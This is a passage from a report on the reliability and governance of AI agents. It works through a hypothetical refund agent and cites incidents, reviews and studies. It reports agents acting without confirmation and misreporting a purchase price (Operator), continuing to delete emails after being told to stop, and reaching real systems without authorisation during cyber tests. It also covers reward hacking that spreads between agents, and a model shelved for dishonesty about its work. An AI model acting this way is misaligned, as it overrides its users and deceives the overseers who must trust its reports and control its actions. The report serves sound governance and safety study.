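| | Unhealthy dependency: users rely on the agent too much | 54 | 7.8% | 0.81 |

The shares add up to more than 100% because one incident can involve several failures. The kappa values show that trained researchers can apply the categories fairly consistently.

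The counts are a poor guide to how often agents fail in ordinary use. They cover only publicly reported cases, and companies rarely publicise mistakes that their reviewers catch. The sample also includes conversational systems that this report would not classify as agents. For instance, ChatGPT's invention of newspaper articles counts toward unclear provenance.

All twelve kinds of failure occurred both when people took part in each step and when the agent worked more independently. Wang and colleagues infer that reducing autonomy changes the form a failure takes but not whether it happens. Their data can't show that failures are just as likely with less autonomy, because nobody knows how many deployments ran at each level. Reducing autonomy could prevent most failures and still leave some of every kind.

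The incidents are more useful for showing how an approval step can fail:

- **It doesn't cover the harmful action.** A financial firm's agent exported 45,000 customer records after someone phrased the request as routine administration.
- **The agent inherits a person's authority.** Amazon's Kiro agent received an engineer's elevated access, bypassed a two-person sign-off and took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours.
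- **The reviewer approves by reflex.** The step exists, but nobody uses it to make a decision.
- **The agent skips it.** OpenAI's Operator did this when it bought a dozen eggs.

Attempts to interrupt an agent can also fail. A Meta alignment director watched an OpenClaw agent delete emails from her inbox and repeatedly told it from her phone to stop. It kept going, and had irreversibly deleted more than 200 emails by the time she reached her computer and ended the process.

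### The Operator purchase

OpenAI's Operator, released in January 2025, carried out tasks in a web browser. Before the release, OpenAI ran the model without safeguards on 100 typical tasks and found 13 errors, five of them to some degree irreversible or possibly severe. According to OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), the main remedy was to have the agent ask for confirmation before actions such as buying something or sending an email. OpenAI estimated that confirmations reduced the risk from mistakes by about 90%.

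In The Washington Post's *I let ChatGPT’s new ‘agent’ manage my life* (2025), technology columnist Geoffrey Fowler describes asking Operator to find the cheapest dozen eggs he could have delivered. He logged in to grocery services for the search, which also gave the agent access to his saved credit cards. Operator found eggs for $5.99 at a shop with a $20 minimum order, then switched to Instacart. Fowler walked away from his computer, and a few minutes later his credit card app alerted him to a purchase.

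OpenAI's agent Operator bought eggs for $13.19, and fees and a tip brought the total to $31.43. It reported the purchase only afterwards and gave the price as $19.68. OpenAI said Operator had made a mistake and fallen short of its safeguards.

The confirmation step's basic weakness was that the model decided when to use it. In OpenAI's tests on 607 tasks, Operator asked for confirmation in an average of 92% of the cases where it should have. This kind of approval gate depends on the reliability of the agent it is supposed to control. Fowler couldn't have rejected the purchase because Operator never asked him to confirm it.

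Operator's successor, ChatGPT agent, also relied on the model to ask for confirmation. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports an overall confirmation rate of 91.0%, about the same as Operator's, though OpenAI considers the figure an underestimate. The confirmation rate for financial transactions was 100%, with no comparable figure for Operator, but the model still had to recognise that it was about to make a purchase. A payment service that refused to charge the card until Fowler confirmed would have stopped the order even if Operator had failed to ask.

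## What can still go wrong when an agent is reliable and well governed?

Suppose the retailer keeps the refund agent that makes five errors a day and gives it proper controls. The agent now has an owner, a kill switch and its own payment credential. Software rejects any refund above the order's price and stops all payments once the day's total reaches $60,000. Employees check the riskiest requests. If these controls catch four of the five errors, mistakes cost the retailer about $50 a day, though automation complacency may lower the catch rate over time. The fault that would have repeated a year's refunds and cost $18.25 million can now cost at most $60,000 a day until someone stops it.

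Few companies would spend much to improve an agent that is already reliable and well governed. The remaining danger comes mostly from things the tests didn't cover, such as very rare events, unfamiliar conditions, faults that many copies of a model share, and interactions between agents that each pass their own tests.

### Rare severe events

An agent that rarely fails overall can fail much more often under particular conditions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the open internet. One partner had built all the tests. As is standard for such tests, the models ran without the cyber safeguards of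 the released versions.

Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe, a rate of one incident per 120 million transcripts. An earlier search covered about 141,000 transcripts from tests in which Anthropic believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents, or one per 47,000. This second rate is about 2,500 times as high and is more relevant to anyone planning a similar test.

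The refund agent's record could mislead in the same way. Suppose a dangerous fault can occur only while the payment system is recovering from an outage, which happens on two days a year. After a year without a disaster, the agent has handled 365,000 requests, but only 2,000 of them on those days. At 95% confidence, 365,000 requests without a failure would put the failure rate below 0.001%. With only 2,000, the rate could still be as high as 0.15%, or one or two failures on each recovery day.

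A clean record also depends on how thoroughly someone has searched for incidents. Anthropic missed a set of transcripts in which the model had internet access during its earlier search, and found the fourth incident only while assembling records for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

Severe incidents often combine several failures. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) describes four levels of failure in cyber tests that affected real systems. The agent finds a route to the internet (a component failure), continues past the intended sandbox (a failure of its operating loop) and acts on real systems without authorisation (a failure of conduct). Oversight of the test environment is also weak (a failure of governance). Such combinations would be extremely rare if the failures were independent, but a single misconfiguration can make several likely at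 once.

### Waymo and the limits of a tested domain

Driverless cars have a much better documented safety record than office agents, because their operators count the miles. In November 2026, Fortune reported on Waymo's analysis of its own driverless taxis, which run in several US cities. The analysis found that they had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026. The result depends on which drivers and roads Waymo treated as comparable, but the difference is large.

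On 11 November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways because of two incidents, which Paoletto (2026) describes in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. Three cars entered an active construction closure on Highway 101, and a car tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic on Highway 280. The Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) dates the closure incident to 5 November. The department said cars had repeatedly entered construction zones despite corrective measures.

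Waymo replied that the construction-zone incidents had caused no injuries or collisions. It also paused freeway driving elsewhere. Freeways had been open to its cars in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Waymo had already halted freeway rides in California once that year (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

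The safety analysis and the regulator's concern are compatible. A car that drives into a closed construction zone and hits nobody doesn't count as an injury crash. An overall average can also hide poor results on one type of road. Suppose comparable human drivers would have had 1,000 injury crashes over the same miles, 50 of them on freeways. An 82% reduction would leave Waymo with 180. Even if 100 of those were on freeways, twice the human number, the overall reduction would still be 82%. Waymo's actual freeway record may be far better, but the overall figure doesn't show that.

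Even 270 million miles are too few to establish how often the rarest crashes happen. If comparable human drivers had one fatal crash per 100 million miles, they would average 2.7 over that distance. A fleet that was no safer would have about a 7% chance of having none.

A robotaxi also has a narrower domain than an office agent. It drives within a defined area and can do little except steer, brake and accelerate, while an office agent may have to deal with anything people write to it, using dozens of tools. If unusual road conditions can still cause trouble after millions of miles, a few hundred test cases are unlikely to cover everything an office agent will meet. However, the office agent's mistakes are usually less dangerous and often easier to undo.

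A clear domain makes it easier to respond to a problem. California could close freeways to Waymo and still let it drive on city streets. According to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026), the restriction covers both Waymo's driverless-testing and deployment permits. The company therefore can't use driverless tests on those freeways to show that it has fixed the problem.

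The refund agent could have similar trouble during a postal strike. Suppose 3,000 customers report late parcels in one day, and the policy allows a refund for any parcel more than ten days late. The agent follows the policy and issues 1,200 refunds before it reaches the $60,000 cap. A week later most of the parcels arrive, so many customers have both the goods and the money, while 1,800 others are still waiting for an answer. The cap limits the loss, but the retailer had tested the agent only on days when parcels were late for unrelated reasons.

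### Faults that many copies share

The three cars in the construction closure also illustrate how copies of one system can make the same mistake. Public accounts don't establish the technical cause, but cars running the same driving software can share a weakness, whereas human drivers vary more. But one correction to shared software can also improve the whole fleet.

An average failure rate doesn't show whether agents share a fault. Suppose 1,000 companies use agents built on the same model, and each agent has a 0.1% chance of a serious failure on any day. If the failures are independent, about one company has a failure each day, and the model's provider can help it. If the failures all come from a shared fault, there may be none for years and then 1,000 in one morning. The average is one a day in both cases. A staged release can limit how many agents a faulty update reaches at first, but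 it doesn't help with a fault that every copy already has.

A control can also fail because it shares the agent's faults. Suppose the retailer adds a second AI system to check the refund agent's decisions. If the checker misses 10% of errors, only one of the agent's errors gets through every two days, instead of five a day. This assumes the checker is no more likely to miss the agent's errors than errors from other sources. If both systems run on the same model and misread the return policy in the same way, the checker might miss 60% of the agent's errors, letting three through each day.

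Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model strongly tended to fail together. They conclude that engineers can't multiply the agents' reliabilities to get the reliability of the group. Their paper is a review and gives no general figure for the correlation, so the retailer would have to measure it. Testing the checker on the refund agent's own past mistakes would give a more realistic catch rate than testing it on invented errors.

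### Long chains of delegation

Agents that pass work to one another can lose a restriction along the way. In some experiments that Pan and colleagues cite, agents violated their authorisation more often as the chain of delegation grew longer, even when the group completed more of its tasks. This happened in certain hierarchies with a central agent in charge, so it may not apply to other arrangements.

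In the earlier example of the missing parcel, the customer's address was meant to go no further than the delivery firm. If each handoff between agents has a 98% chance of preserving that restriction, it survives five handoffs 90% of the time and ten handoffs 82% of the time.

Adding agents doesn't necessarily improve a decision either. According to work that Pan and colleagues discuss, a single ideal decision maker can do at least as well as a chain of agents with the same information. Handoffs can lose or distort information, and they add none unless an agent checks a new source. A second agent that reads only the first agent's summary can't recover what the summary left out, but it can catch something the first couldn't if it also reads the customer's bank record.

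### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents can also copy bad behaviour from each other's work, such as reward hacking, which means passing an automated check by exploiting a flaw in it. Vaid (2026) studied this in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents and six frontier models, reported in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*.

Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade agents to bypass the tests or write code for particular test inputs, and told them to stop and explain why if they couldn't complete the task. An honest agent could therefore submit correct code that failed or report the faulty test. An agent could cheat by writing code that returned the wrong answer only for that test's input.

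In the team experiments, agents could read a shared record of code their teammates had submitted. In the basic design, software labelled code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it didn't, so the faulty test made it accept code that cheated and reject correct code.

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| No teammates' work (agent working alone) | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
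| A teammate's cheat, labelled accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, and almost always rejected | 34% |

These results come from several experiments with one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, so small differences between rows mean little, but the large ones are clear. An agent that looked fairly reliable when tested alone almost always cheated after seeing a teammate succeed by cheating.

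In the first round of a team experiment, 33% of agents cheated even though the record was still empty and they had no example to copy. Vaid traced this to a sentence telling agents that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. Single agents that saw the sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team agents with an empty record and no such sentence cheated in 4 of 68.

Rejecting a cheat gave limited protection. The AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them still cheated. Vaid gives two possible explanations. Agents may treat an "accepted" label as permission, which would explain why the label made such a difference. The record also shows agents how to pass the faulty test, even when the code in it was rejected. Vaid didn't test whether removing rejected cheats from the record would stop them from spreading.

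Warnings helped more when they came before the system accepted the cheat. After an honest agent posted a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat had no label, compared with 82% when it was recorded as accepted. In another experiment with unlabelled work, one warning reduced the number of cheaters from 61 of 80 to 12, and two warnings reduced it to 2.

Cheating sometimes carried over to new work. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a second problem in the same conversation, even though the record was now empty, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the difference mostly disappeared (39% against 32%).

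Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater in each network. Each agent could see the unlabelled work of six neighbours. Of those with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When honest agents stayed silent, cheating rose from 11% to 30% over four rounds, but it reached only 12% when they posted warnings. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so cheating didn't always persist.

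The results varied by model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so a company shouldn't assume that every model from one developer is safe. All of Vaid's tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, so a company can't use the percentages to predict how often agents will cheat at work.

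Testing each agent separately may not be enough. Suppose ten copies of the refund agent share a case history, and the payment system accepts a refund only if the agent has ticked a box marked "identity checked". One copy ticks the box without checking, and the refund goes through. The other copies can now see that a case was approved with less work. If they do the same, the retailer's records will show a completed identity check for every refund, including those where no check was done.

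### Where one organisation's control ends

The retailer could at least stop all ten copies, because it owns them. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, which Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government in August 2026, distinguishes three settings by how much governance the interacting agents share.

| Setting | Who governs the agents | Example at the retailer |
|---|---|---|
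| **Singular** | One organisation governs all of them | The refund agent asks the retailer's own fraud-checking agent for advice |
| **Federated** | Several organisations follow agreed rules | The refund agent exchanges claims with delivery firms' agents on a shared platform |
| **Open** | No central authority governs them | Customers' personal agents request refunds over the internet |

Each step away from singular governance leaves the retailer with less control. It can switch off its own fraud-checking agent, but if a delivery firm's agent is faulty, it can only ask the firm to fix it. It may not know who runs a customer's agent. If thousands of customers' agents discovered the same weakness in the refund policy, the retailer could close its refund service but couldn't stop the agents from trying to exploit the weakness.

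The Australian report provides a framework for such failures but doesn't measure how often they occur. Its main practical use is to show which failures a company can't prevent alone. A high governance rating for the retailer's own agents, then, doesn't cover the other agents they interact with.

### METR's review of Anthropic's self-assessment

Even a company with extensive safety staff can struggle to grade its own controls. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) assesses the risk of catastrophic harm from its models, including harm from misalignment, in which a model acts on goals its developers didn't intend. Anthropic rated the misalignment risk as low, up from "very low" in its previous report, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary from a security blog.

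Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's view in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk from misalignment was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

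The reason for a low rating matters. Harm may be unlikely because the model can't cause it, because the model won't try, or because a control would stop it. Evidence that a model won't try is hard to interpret if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test, and Anthropic's report lists this among its limitations. Inability is easier to demonstrate, using difficult tasks, but it may not last. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5, one of the models in the report, on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. METR judged that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but the tasks were no longer hard enough to establish an upper limit on its abilities.

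Jurkovic and colleagues also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They based this on examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version of its report.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they relied solely on the internal version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it made no redactions. In November, after getting much more access, METR published *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers another section, on AI systems that automate research. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

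METR had more access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other AI developers. That may be a good reason, but readers have to rely on METR's judgment.

### Grading one's own governance

METR's review gives organisations a reason to record why they believe each failure is unlikely. Suppose the refund agent has never split a large refund into several small ones to get around a limit. The retailer may have blocked split payments, or the agent may never have worked out how to make them, in which case the next model might. The record is clean either way, so the retailer should raise its governance rating only if it has a block in place and has tested it.

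The grading method must also be able to produce a bad grade. The retailer could give its assessors a test copy of the deployment with one control secretly switched off, such as the daily payment cap. If they still rate it as well governed, they probably checked the policy and not the software. Gaps in real controls can go unnoticed for a long time. According to the security blog's commentary, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in one of its classifiers, software that screens for dangerous material, and raised an earlier risk rating as a result.

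An outside assessor helps, which is why the highest of the three assurance levels in the Agent Reliability Profile requires one. But an assessor who sees only documents selected by the organisation may repeat the organisation's mistakes. The assessor needs access to raw logs, failed tests and the running system, and readers need to know what the organisation withheld.

Some claims will remain hard to verify. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that AI companies don't yet make structured, standardised claims about risk that outsiders can clearly confirm or refute. The retailer's claims are easier to verify if they are bounded, such as a claim that its payment system never releases more than $60,000 in a day.

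## How do organisations make agents more reliable and better governed?

An organisation can release an agent in stages, giving it more freedom when the evidence supports this and less when its results get worse. *AI Agents in Action* (2026), a playbook from the World Economic Forum and the consultancy Capgemini, describes such a process in detail. IMDA also recommends gradual release in its framework for Singapore.

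The retailer could try this with the refund agent at its worst, when it gets 150 of 1,000 daily requests wrong and can pay any amount.

### Five stages for the refund agent

Neither the Forum nor IMDA sets numerical thresholds, so the ones in the table are illustrative. A severe failure here means the agent tries to pay the wrong person, pay more than the order's price or pay the same refund twice, even if a control blocks the payment.

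| Stage | Evidence required | Permission granted | Trigger for demotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1. Inventory** | None | None; the retailer suspends the agent's payment credential | Not applicable |
| **2. Sandbox** | A named owner, a written scope and a list of everything the agent can reach | Decide copies of past requests, using a simulated payment system | The owner leaves without a successor |
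| **3. Supervised pilot** | No severe failures in 3,000 independent cases, ordinary errors below 2%, and a successful test of the stop switch | Propose refunds to real customers; an employee approves each one | A severe failure, or errors above 3% in a week |
| **4. Limited release** | Four weeks of errors below 2%, reviewers who catch most planted errors, and a rehearsal of cancelling wrong payments | Pay up to $100 per refund and $5,000 a day without approval | A severe failure, or 15 errors in a week |
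| **5. Wider release** | 3,000 live refunds that staff have checked, with no severe failures | Pay up to $60,000 a day; employees approve only the riskiest refunds | A severe failure, or a jump in errors in the daily sample |

The retailer may have to find the agent before fixing it. A search for every program that holds a payment credential would reveal the agent even if nobody had registered it. The World Economic Forum proposes bringing informal agents into the formal process once they touch company systems, operate across teams or take actions with serious consequences.

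The Forum also separates the deployment owner, who answers for the agent's results, from the risk owner, who approves its authority. If one manager did both, the person who benefits from faster refunds would also decide how much the agent may pay out.

In the sandbox, the retailer already knows the right answer to each request. It can add failing tools, ambiguous complaints and messages from fraudsters, and staff can practise stopping the agent while it runs. Google and the Singapore government found several problems this way in agents that operate a browser, according to IMDA. An agent that filled in applications for social assistance often included personal details the application didn't need. In another test, an agent sometimes opened arbitrary web addresses when a malicious chatbot told it to.

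A sandbox can't reproduce everything customers do, so the pilot uses real requests. The retailer estimates the agent's error rate on live cases from employees' corrections, and plants errors to measure how many mistakes the employees catch. If they catch few, weeks with few corrections are weak evidence that the agent is reliable, and the retailer should fix the review before taking the pilot further.

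A limited release can restrict an agent's users, tools and systems as well as its spending. When GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency, introduced coding agents in October 2025, only its own employees could use them, only on lower-risk systems, and without MCP connections to other tools. Meanwhile, GovTech set up central logging and a way to connect to approved servers. In 2026 it began extending the agents to developers in other agencies, with contractors to follow.

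The refund agent's $5,000 daily limit allows about 100 refunds at an average of $50 each. If staff check all of them afterwards, they will check about 3,000 in 30 days.

A demotion rule has to distinguish bad luck from a real decline. If the agent normally gets 1% of 700 weekly refunds wrong, it averages seven errors a week, and a rule that demotes it at 15 would be triggered by chance in fewer than 1% of weeks. If its error rate rose to 3%, the rule would have about a 93% chance of triggering in the first week. A rise to 2% would be harder to detect, with a 43% chance of triggering the rule each week.

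The Forum lists events that should lead to a new authorisation, including incidents and tool changes, but each organisation decides what the agent may do in the meantime. Cutting the agent's permissions before investigating is safer, because the investigation could take weeks.

### Making the agent more reliable

The refund agent's 15% error rate is too high for it to leave the sandbox. The table shows one way the retailer might reduce the rate.

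| Measure | Requests the agent decides each day | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 150 | 15% |
| Send three difficult kinds of request to staff | 800 | 60 | 7.5% |
| Calculate dates and prices in ordinary code | 800 | 20 | 2.5% |
| Pass the 50 least certain requests to staff | 750 | 8 | 1.1% |

Narrowing the task helps most when errors cluster. In this example, foreign-currency orders, split deliveries and injury claims make up 200 requests but account for 90 of the errors. Staff now decide 250 requests a day, which is more work than an ideal agent would leave them but less than reviewing all 1,000.

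Ordinary code can then work out whether an order is within the return period and how much the customer paid, and pass the results to the agent. IMDA generally prefers fixed rules like these to instructions in a prompt. Cyber Sierra, a Singapore company, took a similar approach with an agent that answers security questionnaires. The agent made mistakes when it read expired documents, so the company recorded each document's version and expiry date and had software select the current ones. The same method would stop the refund agent from reading last year's return policy.

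The last step depends on the agent tending to be less confident when it is wrong. In the table, the 50 least certain requests contain 12 of the 20 remaining errors, whereas a random 50 would contain about one.

The retailer then needs to know whether the lower error rate is stable. IMDA recommends repeating tests, making small changes to the inputs and checking the whole workflow. A test of only the final answer would miss an agent that skipped the identity check but still arrived at the right refund.

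AWS's *Appendix A*, a checklist of 150 practices for running agents, includes making tasks idempotent, so that doing a task twice has the same effect as doing it once. If each refund had its own number and the payment system paid only once per number, an agent that resubmitted a year's refunds would cost the retailer nothing. The checklist is less helpful for deciding where to start, because 90 of its practices have a high risk rating.

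### Tightening the controls

A lower error rate doesn't limit the cost of any one mistake, so the retailer also needs to improve the agent's controls:

- **Identity:** The agent gets its own credential, linked to its owner. Logs can then distinguish its payments from those of other programs.
- **Least privilege:** It can read orders and request refunds, but it can't edit orders or change a customer's bank details.
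- **Caps:** The payment system limits each refund, the daily total and the number of payments per customer. A separate cap limits what the agent spends on computing.
- **Approval gates:** An employee must approve any payment the retailer couldn't recover. If the approval system fails, the payment waits.
- **Logs:** The agent can't edit or delete the record of its actions.
- **Stop and rollback:** Staff practise pausing the agent, revoking its credential and cancelling queued payments. Stopping only the model could leave hundreds of payments in the queue.
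- **Incident review:** The owner investigates near misses as well as losses, including payments that a cap blocked.

Terminal 3, a Hong Kong company, combines several of these controls in its payroll agent, which is among IMDA's case studies. Each month the head of human resources issues a credential that specifies which employee records the agent can use and the largest total it can transfer. Secure hardware blocks anything outside those limits, and salaries and bank details never reach the agent. The transfer limit wouldn't catch every mistake, since two employees could receive each other's pay without changing the total.

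Other organisations set approval rules by type of task. Dayos, a Singapore software company, rates each kind of IT request by severity, reversibility and whether a person could realistically review it. Its agent handles 60% of requests without an engineer, including those for password resets and access. For another 30%, such as failed connections between systems, it diagnoses the problem but needs an engineer's approval to fix it. The agent doesn't work on the remaining 10%, which include security changes and releases to live systems.

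Dayos treats the first group as fully reversible and has a reviewer audit a selection of cases every two weeks. That seems too generous for access requests, because a person granted access by mistake may copy confidential files before the company withdraws it.

### How many trials are enough?

The 3,000 cases in the sandbox come from a standard calculation. Let *p* be the agent's chance of a severe failure on each request. If the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is

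(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

The retailer wants to show that *p* is below 1 in 1,000. If *p* were exactly that, the chance of a clean run would fall to 5% when 0.999ⁿ = 0.05, which gives

*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(0.999) ≈ 3,000.

After 3,000 trials without a severe failure, the retailer can say with 95% confidence that severe failures occur in fewer than 1 in 1,000 cases. In general, after *n* trials without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate at 95% confidence is about 3/*n*.

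One failure doesn't have to end the test, but it makes the test longer. The retailer then needs the combined chance of zero or one failure to be 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ + *np*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.05.

With *p* at 1 in 1,000, this gives about 4,740 trials. A longer test is also less likely to reject a good agent. The last column shows how often an agent would pass if its true rate of severe failure were only 1 in 10,000.

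| Severe failures allowed | Trials needed | Chance that the good agent passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 74% |
| 1 | 4,740 | 92% |
| 2 | 6,300 | 97% |

The retailer has to choose a row before it starts testing. Suppose it plans 3,000 trials, sees one failure and then extends the test to 4,740. An agent with a true failure rate of 1 in 1,000 now has two chances to pass, and its chance of passing rises from 5% to about 7.6%.

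The trials must also be independent, and running 100 cases 30 times each doesn't give 3,000 independent trials. If an agent handles one injury claim safely, it will probably handle the same claim safely again. A common approximation for the effective number of trials is

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*),

where *m* is the number of runs per case and *r* is the correlation between runs of the same case. With *r* at 0.5, the 3,000 runs are worth about 194 independent trials. The upper limit on severe failures is then about 1 in 65.

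Even a proper test leaves a lot of risk, because at 750 requests a day, a severe failure rate just below 1 in 1,000 would still mean about five severe failures a week. To show that the rate is below 1 in 100,000, the retailer would need 300,000 trials without a severe failure, or 400 days of requests, but it can set a payment cap much sooner.

### When the model or settings change

The calculation assumes that *p* stays the same. If the retailer switches to a new model, the 3,000 trials describe an agent it no longer uses, so they can't show whether the new one is safer.

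If the new version completes 500 trials without a severe failure, those trials alone put its severe failure rate below about 0.6%, which is six times the limit the old version met. Including the 3,000 earlier trials would give a much lower upper limit, but it would assume that the two versions fail equally often. An agent that fails on average once in 500 requests still has a 37% chance of completing 500 trials without a failure.

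Changes to the prompt, tools, refund policy or mix of customers weaken the result for the same reason. The retailer can save some work by running the old and new versions on the same cases and examining every difference. This is a good way to find large problems, but it misses failures too rare to appear in those cases. If developers have used a case to correct the agent, they also need new cases for the final test.

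OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra shows why a newer model needs a fresh test. OpenAI cancelled its release in September 2026, shortly before its planned October debut. The Wall Street Journal article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reported that the model was better than its predecessors at completing difficult tasks without help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it had regressed in two areas: it wasn't always honest about what it had or hadn't done, and it sometimes went ahead without permission or used outside tools when this might be unsafe.

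A refund agent with these faults might tell a customer it had sent a payment when it hadn't, or send one without waiting for approval. A retailer that assumed newer models are always better could introduce both faults with a routine upgrade.

*OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the model had missed its safety standard. Zeff describes such cancellations as rare among major developers. The decision is good evidence that a release gate can stop a commercially valuable model. It is weaker evidence that the standard is set at the right level, because OpenAI set it and judged the result itself. One rejected model also doesn't show how many faulty ones pass.

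### The World Economic Forum and Singapore compared

The Forum's main tool is the Agent Capability and Authorization Profile (ACAP), a seven-section record of what one agent may do in one workflow. If the retailer used the same agent for refunds and for ordering stock, it would need two profiles.

| Section | What it covers | Example for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | Identity and scope | Decides refunds on consumer orders, but not injury claims |
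| **B** | Operating context | Reads one country's orders and customer messages |
| **C** | Authority and consequential events | Pays up to $100 alone; needs approval above that |
| **D** | Controls and enforcement | The payment system rejects larger payments without approval |
| **E** | Evidence and promotion gates | 3,000 independent cases with no severe failures |
| **F** | Monitoring, incidents and changes | Staff count weekly errors and record every model update |
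| **G** | Approvals and review dates | Both owners sign, and review the agent every three months |

The process has three phases: design, deployment and monitoring. An agent can't move to the next phase until the relevant sections are complete and the right people have approved them. Every limit in section C needs a technical control in section D, so a retailer that forbids large refunds only in a policy document would not meet this requirement.

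IMDA's framework is broader and less prescriptive. Its four areas are assessing and limiting risks, making people accountable, applying technical controls, and helping users act responsibly. It gives more attention to matters outside the individual deployment, such as contracts with suppliers and the skills employees might lose. Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI, announced the first version on 22 January 2026 in *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. IMDA revised it in May after feedback from more than 60 companies. Following the framework is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for their agents, as Conventus Law notes in *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*.

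IMDA and the World Economic Forum largely agree on substance. Both call for least privilege, realistic tests, gradual expansion and a fresh review after important changes. Both warn that people who approve too many actions stop reviewing them properly. IMDA suggests tracking how often reviewers reject proposals and how quickly they respond. The World Economic Forum suggests rotating reviewers and testing them on cases with known answers.

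IMDA and the Forum differ somewhat on using AI to supervise AI. IMDA's suggestions include agents that monitor other agents, alongside some human review. The Forum rejects designs that rely solely on AI oversight to protect a critical limit. The Forum's rule is safer for the refund agent, because a second model might misread the return policy in the same way as the first.

The Forum also has a rule that an agent acting on another agent's request can use only the permissions that both agents hold. Suppose the refund agent can pay up to $100 and asks a finance agent that can pay up to $10,000 to send money. The limit is still $100, so the refund agent can't get around its cap by delegating.

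A retailer could use IMDA's framework to choose its controls and the ACAP to record them. But the ACAP wouldn't prove to an outsider that the controls work, because everyone who signs it could work for the retailer. By contrast, the highest level of an Agent Reliability Profile requires an independent assessor.

There is little evidence on how well either approach works. IMDA's case studies show that companies can put its advice into practice, and the Forum drew on workshops and interviews with practitioners. Neither compares incidents at organisations that follow its advice with incidents at those that don't.

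### Where written procedures help and where they don't

Giving an agent a better procedure takes little effort, but it can make the agent perform worse. *When Agent Governance Helps* (Johnson and Naimi, 2026) tested this on CHI-Bench, which has 75 simulated healthcare tasks. The tasks cover prior authorisation (asking an insurer to approve treatment), utilisation management (deciding such requests for the insurer) and care management (coordinating a patient's care). The agents had 87 tools across 20 simulated applications, and a grader checked the records they left.

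Johnson and Naimi added a procedure of about 5,200 characters to the agents' instructions. The procedure came from a larger governance framework, but the experiment left out human approval and software-enforced limits. Under the working distinction between reliability and governance, they tested a way to improve the agents' behaviour rather than testing the controls around them.

The table shows the share of tasks passed without and with the procedure. Where it gives a score instead, the score runs from 0 to 1 and includes partial credit.

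| Model | Prior authorisation | Utilisation management | Care management |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 4.8** | 24% → 40% | 8% → 16% | 2 of 6 → 4 of 6 tasks |
| **Gemini 3.1 Pro** | 12% → 32% | Score fell by 0.248 | No valid result |
| **Kimi 2.7-code** | 12% → 32% | Score fell by 0.021 | Score fell by 0.188 |
| **GPT-5.6 Sol** | 28% → 28% | 20% → 32% | 25% → 8% |

The procedure helped three of the four models on prior authorisation tasks but had no consistent benefit elsewhere. Most comparisons used about 25 tasks with one attempt each, so a single task changes the result by four percentage points. Johnson and Naimi treat even GPT-5.6 Sol's rise from 20% to 32% as noise, because the model's partial-credit scores rose on about as many tasks as they fell on.

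Smaller models gained little from the procedure. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b averaged 0.330 without it and 0.333 with it. Qwen3.6, a 35-billion-parameter model, passed 2 of 20 tasks without the procedure and 1 with it. It passed 4 when Johnson and Naimi replaced the procedure with one sentence telling it to re-read everything it wrote and confirm that the change had persisted.

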